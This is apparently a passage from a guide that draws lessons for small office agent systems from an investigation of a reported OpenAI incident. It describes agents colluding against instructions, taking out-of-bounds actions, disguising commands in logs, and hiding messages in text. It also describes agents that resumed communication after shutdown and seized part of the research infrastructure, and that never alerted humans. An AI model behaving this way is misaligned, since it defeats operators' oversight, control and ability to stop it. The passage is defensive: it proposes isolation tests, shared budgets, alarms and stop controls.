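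The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the explanations of motive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 traces, most too long to read in full, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Its analysis contained mistakes and often reflected the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading.

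This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' terms, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI wanted them to work alone. Hundreds of the agents individually did things they had recognised as out of bounds, so this is not a clean example of safe agents forming an unsafe group. But cooperation made them more capable, and Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that an agent working alone would probably not have reached, even with a very long run.

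OpenAI restricted access to the main model involved, paused some of its training and isolated agents more strictly. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

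### What carries over to tailoring

The treasurer's system is very different from OpenAI's test. It has five agents rather than tens of thousands, its jobs take minutes, and nobody has asked it to break into anything. OpenAI also found that its model became more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI measured this itself on a hacking test, so the result doesn't give a rate for office work, but it is a good reason not to expect such attacks from expense apps.

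Developers of tailoring systems must likewise check whether agents are really isolated. OpenAI had tested the closed environments in which the agents ran, but the agents shared a service for installing software. Tailoring systems also have many shared places, such as user profiles, comments in documents, template folders and agents' saved notes. According to OpenAI, unauthorised contact often began when an agent left itself a reminder and other agents found it.

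To test isolation, the developer can have each agent write a unique, harmless phrase everywhere it can write. A program then searches for that phrase in everything the other agents can read. With five agents, testing every pair in both directions takes 20 checks. The developer should repeat these checks after every update. A developer with many customers should also check that one customer's agents can't find phrases written by another customer's agents. Passing these tests doesn't prove isolation, because the agents may not have tried every route.

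Office agents can also be given impossible tasks. If a treasurer asks an agent to match every expense to a receipt and one receipt is lost, the agent might invent a match or search in places it shouldn't open. The developer should test the agent with a receipt missing and pass it only if it reports the gap and stops.

The "GO" message shows why a message from one agent should never count as permission. The treasurer's approvals need to reach the system through a channel that no agent can write to. She also can't rely on agents to report each other. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

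### Safeguards for the whole group

Logs of every channel let people reconstruct what a group of agents did. Wijk and colleagues could trace well over 95% of the activity on the main board to agents whose records they had. But logs help only if somebody acts on them, and what OpenAI saw in May did not reach the people who handled the July outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

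Logs can also be wrong. In about 7% of the traces, agents had disguised at least one command. All the cases found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The tools should therefore keep their own record where the agents can't reach it. Even an accurate log may contain a hidden message. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed secret messages inside innocent-looking text undetected 26% of the time. Typed fields leave much less room for this, because a field with four permitted values can carry at most two bits.

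**Limits on spending and the number of agents** should apply to the group as well as to each agent. If each agent may spend £1 and start two more agents with the same allowance, after five rounds there can be 63 agents, which can together spend £63 without any agent breaking its limit. A single shared budget prevents this, as long as starting another agent doesn't add to it.

The evidence for such limits is indirect. Wijk and colleagues attribute the scale of the agents' projects partly to the number launched at once and the size of their budgets, and OpenAI says that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove the incident. But one incident isn't enough to establish a safe limit. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting how many agents may interact in the most important systems, and forcing them to pause if their behaviour crosses a threshold. As a precedent for pauses, they cite the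 2010 "flash crash", when an exchange temporarily halted trading. The treasurer's system could start with a limit of five agents, raised only when a job needs more.

**Alarms on unexpected contact** are easier to set up in a small system than in a research laboratory. The developer can list every permitted channel and have a program raise an alarm when agents use any other. At OpenAI, the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But it had improved those monitors using what the investigation found, so they might do less well against an attack nobody has seen before.

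OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Agents can do a lot in 30 minutes. On the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours, or about 200 every half hour. The treasurer's system should pause the agents immediately and investigate afterwards, because a false alarm would only delay a report.

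**A single stop control for the whole group** has to do more than end the agents that are running. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in July, it erased the messages on the old board, but agents were communicating again within about a day of the tests restarting. Later, on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Activity fell sharply, but other agents carried on and by 19 July had gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

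The control should therefore stop every agent, including any that other agents have started, cancel scheduled jobs, withdraw all passwords and access tokens, and lock the shared notes. It must also work without the agents' cooperation. OpenAI has set clearer rules on who can stop a run but describes fully automatic shutdown as a goal and reports no results for it. A developer can at least rehearse a shutdown by starting all five agents on a practice job, pressing the button, and checking a minute later that nothing is running and the old tokens no longer work.

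A stop control works only on the agents its owner runs. For example, a treasurer who shares a report with a trustee and an auditor can't shut down their agents, so her stop button should also block every agent from the report until she reopens it.
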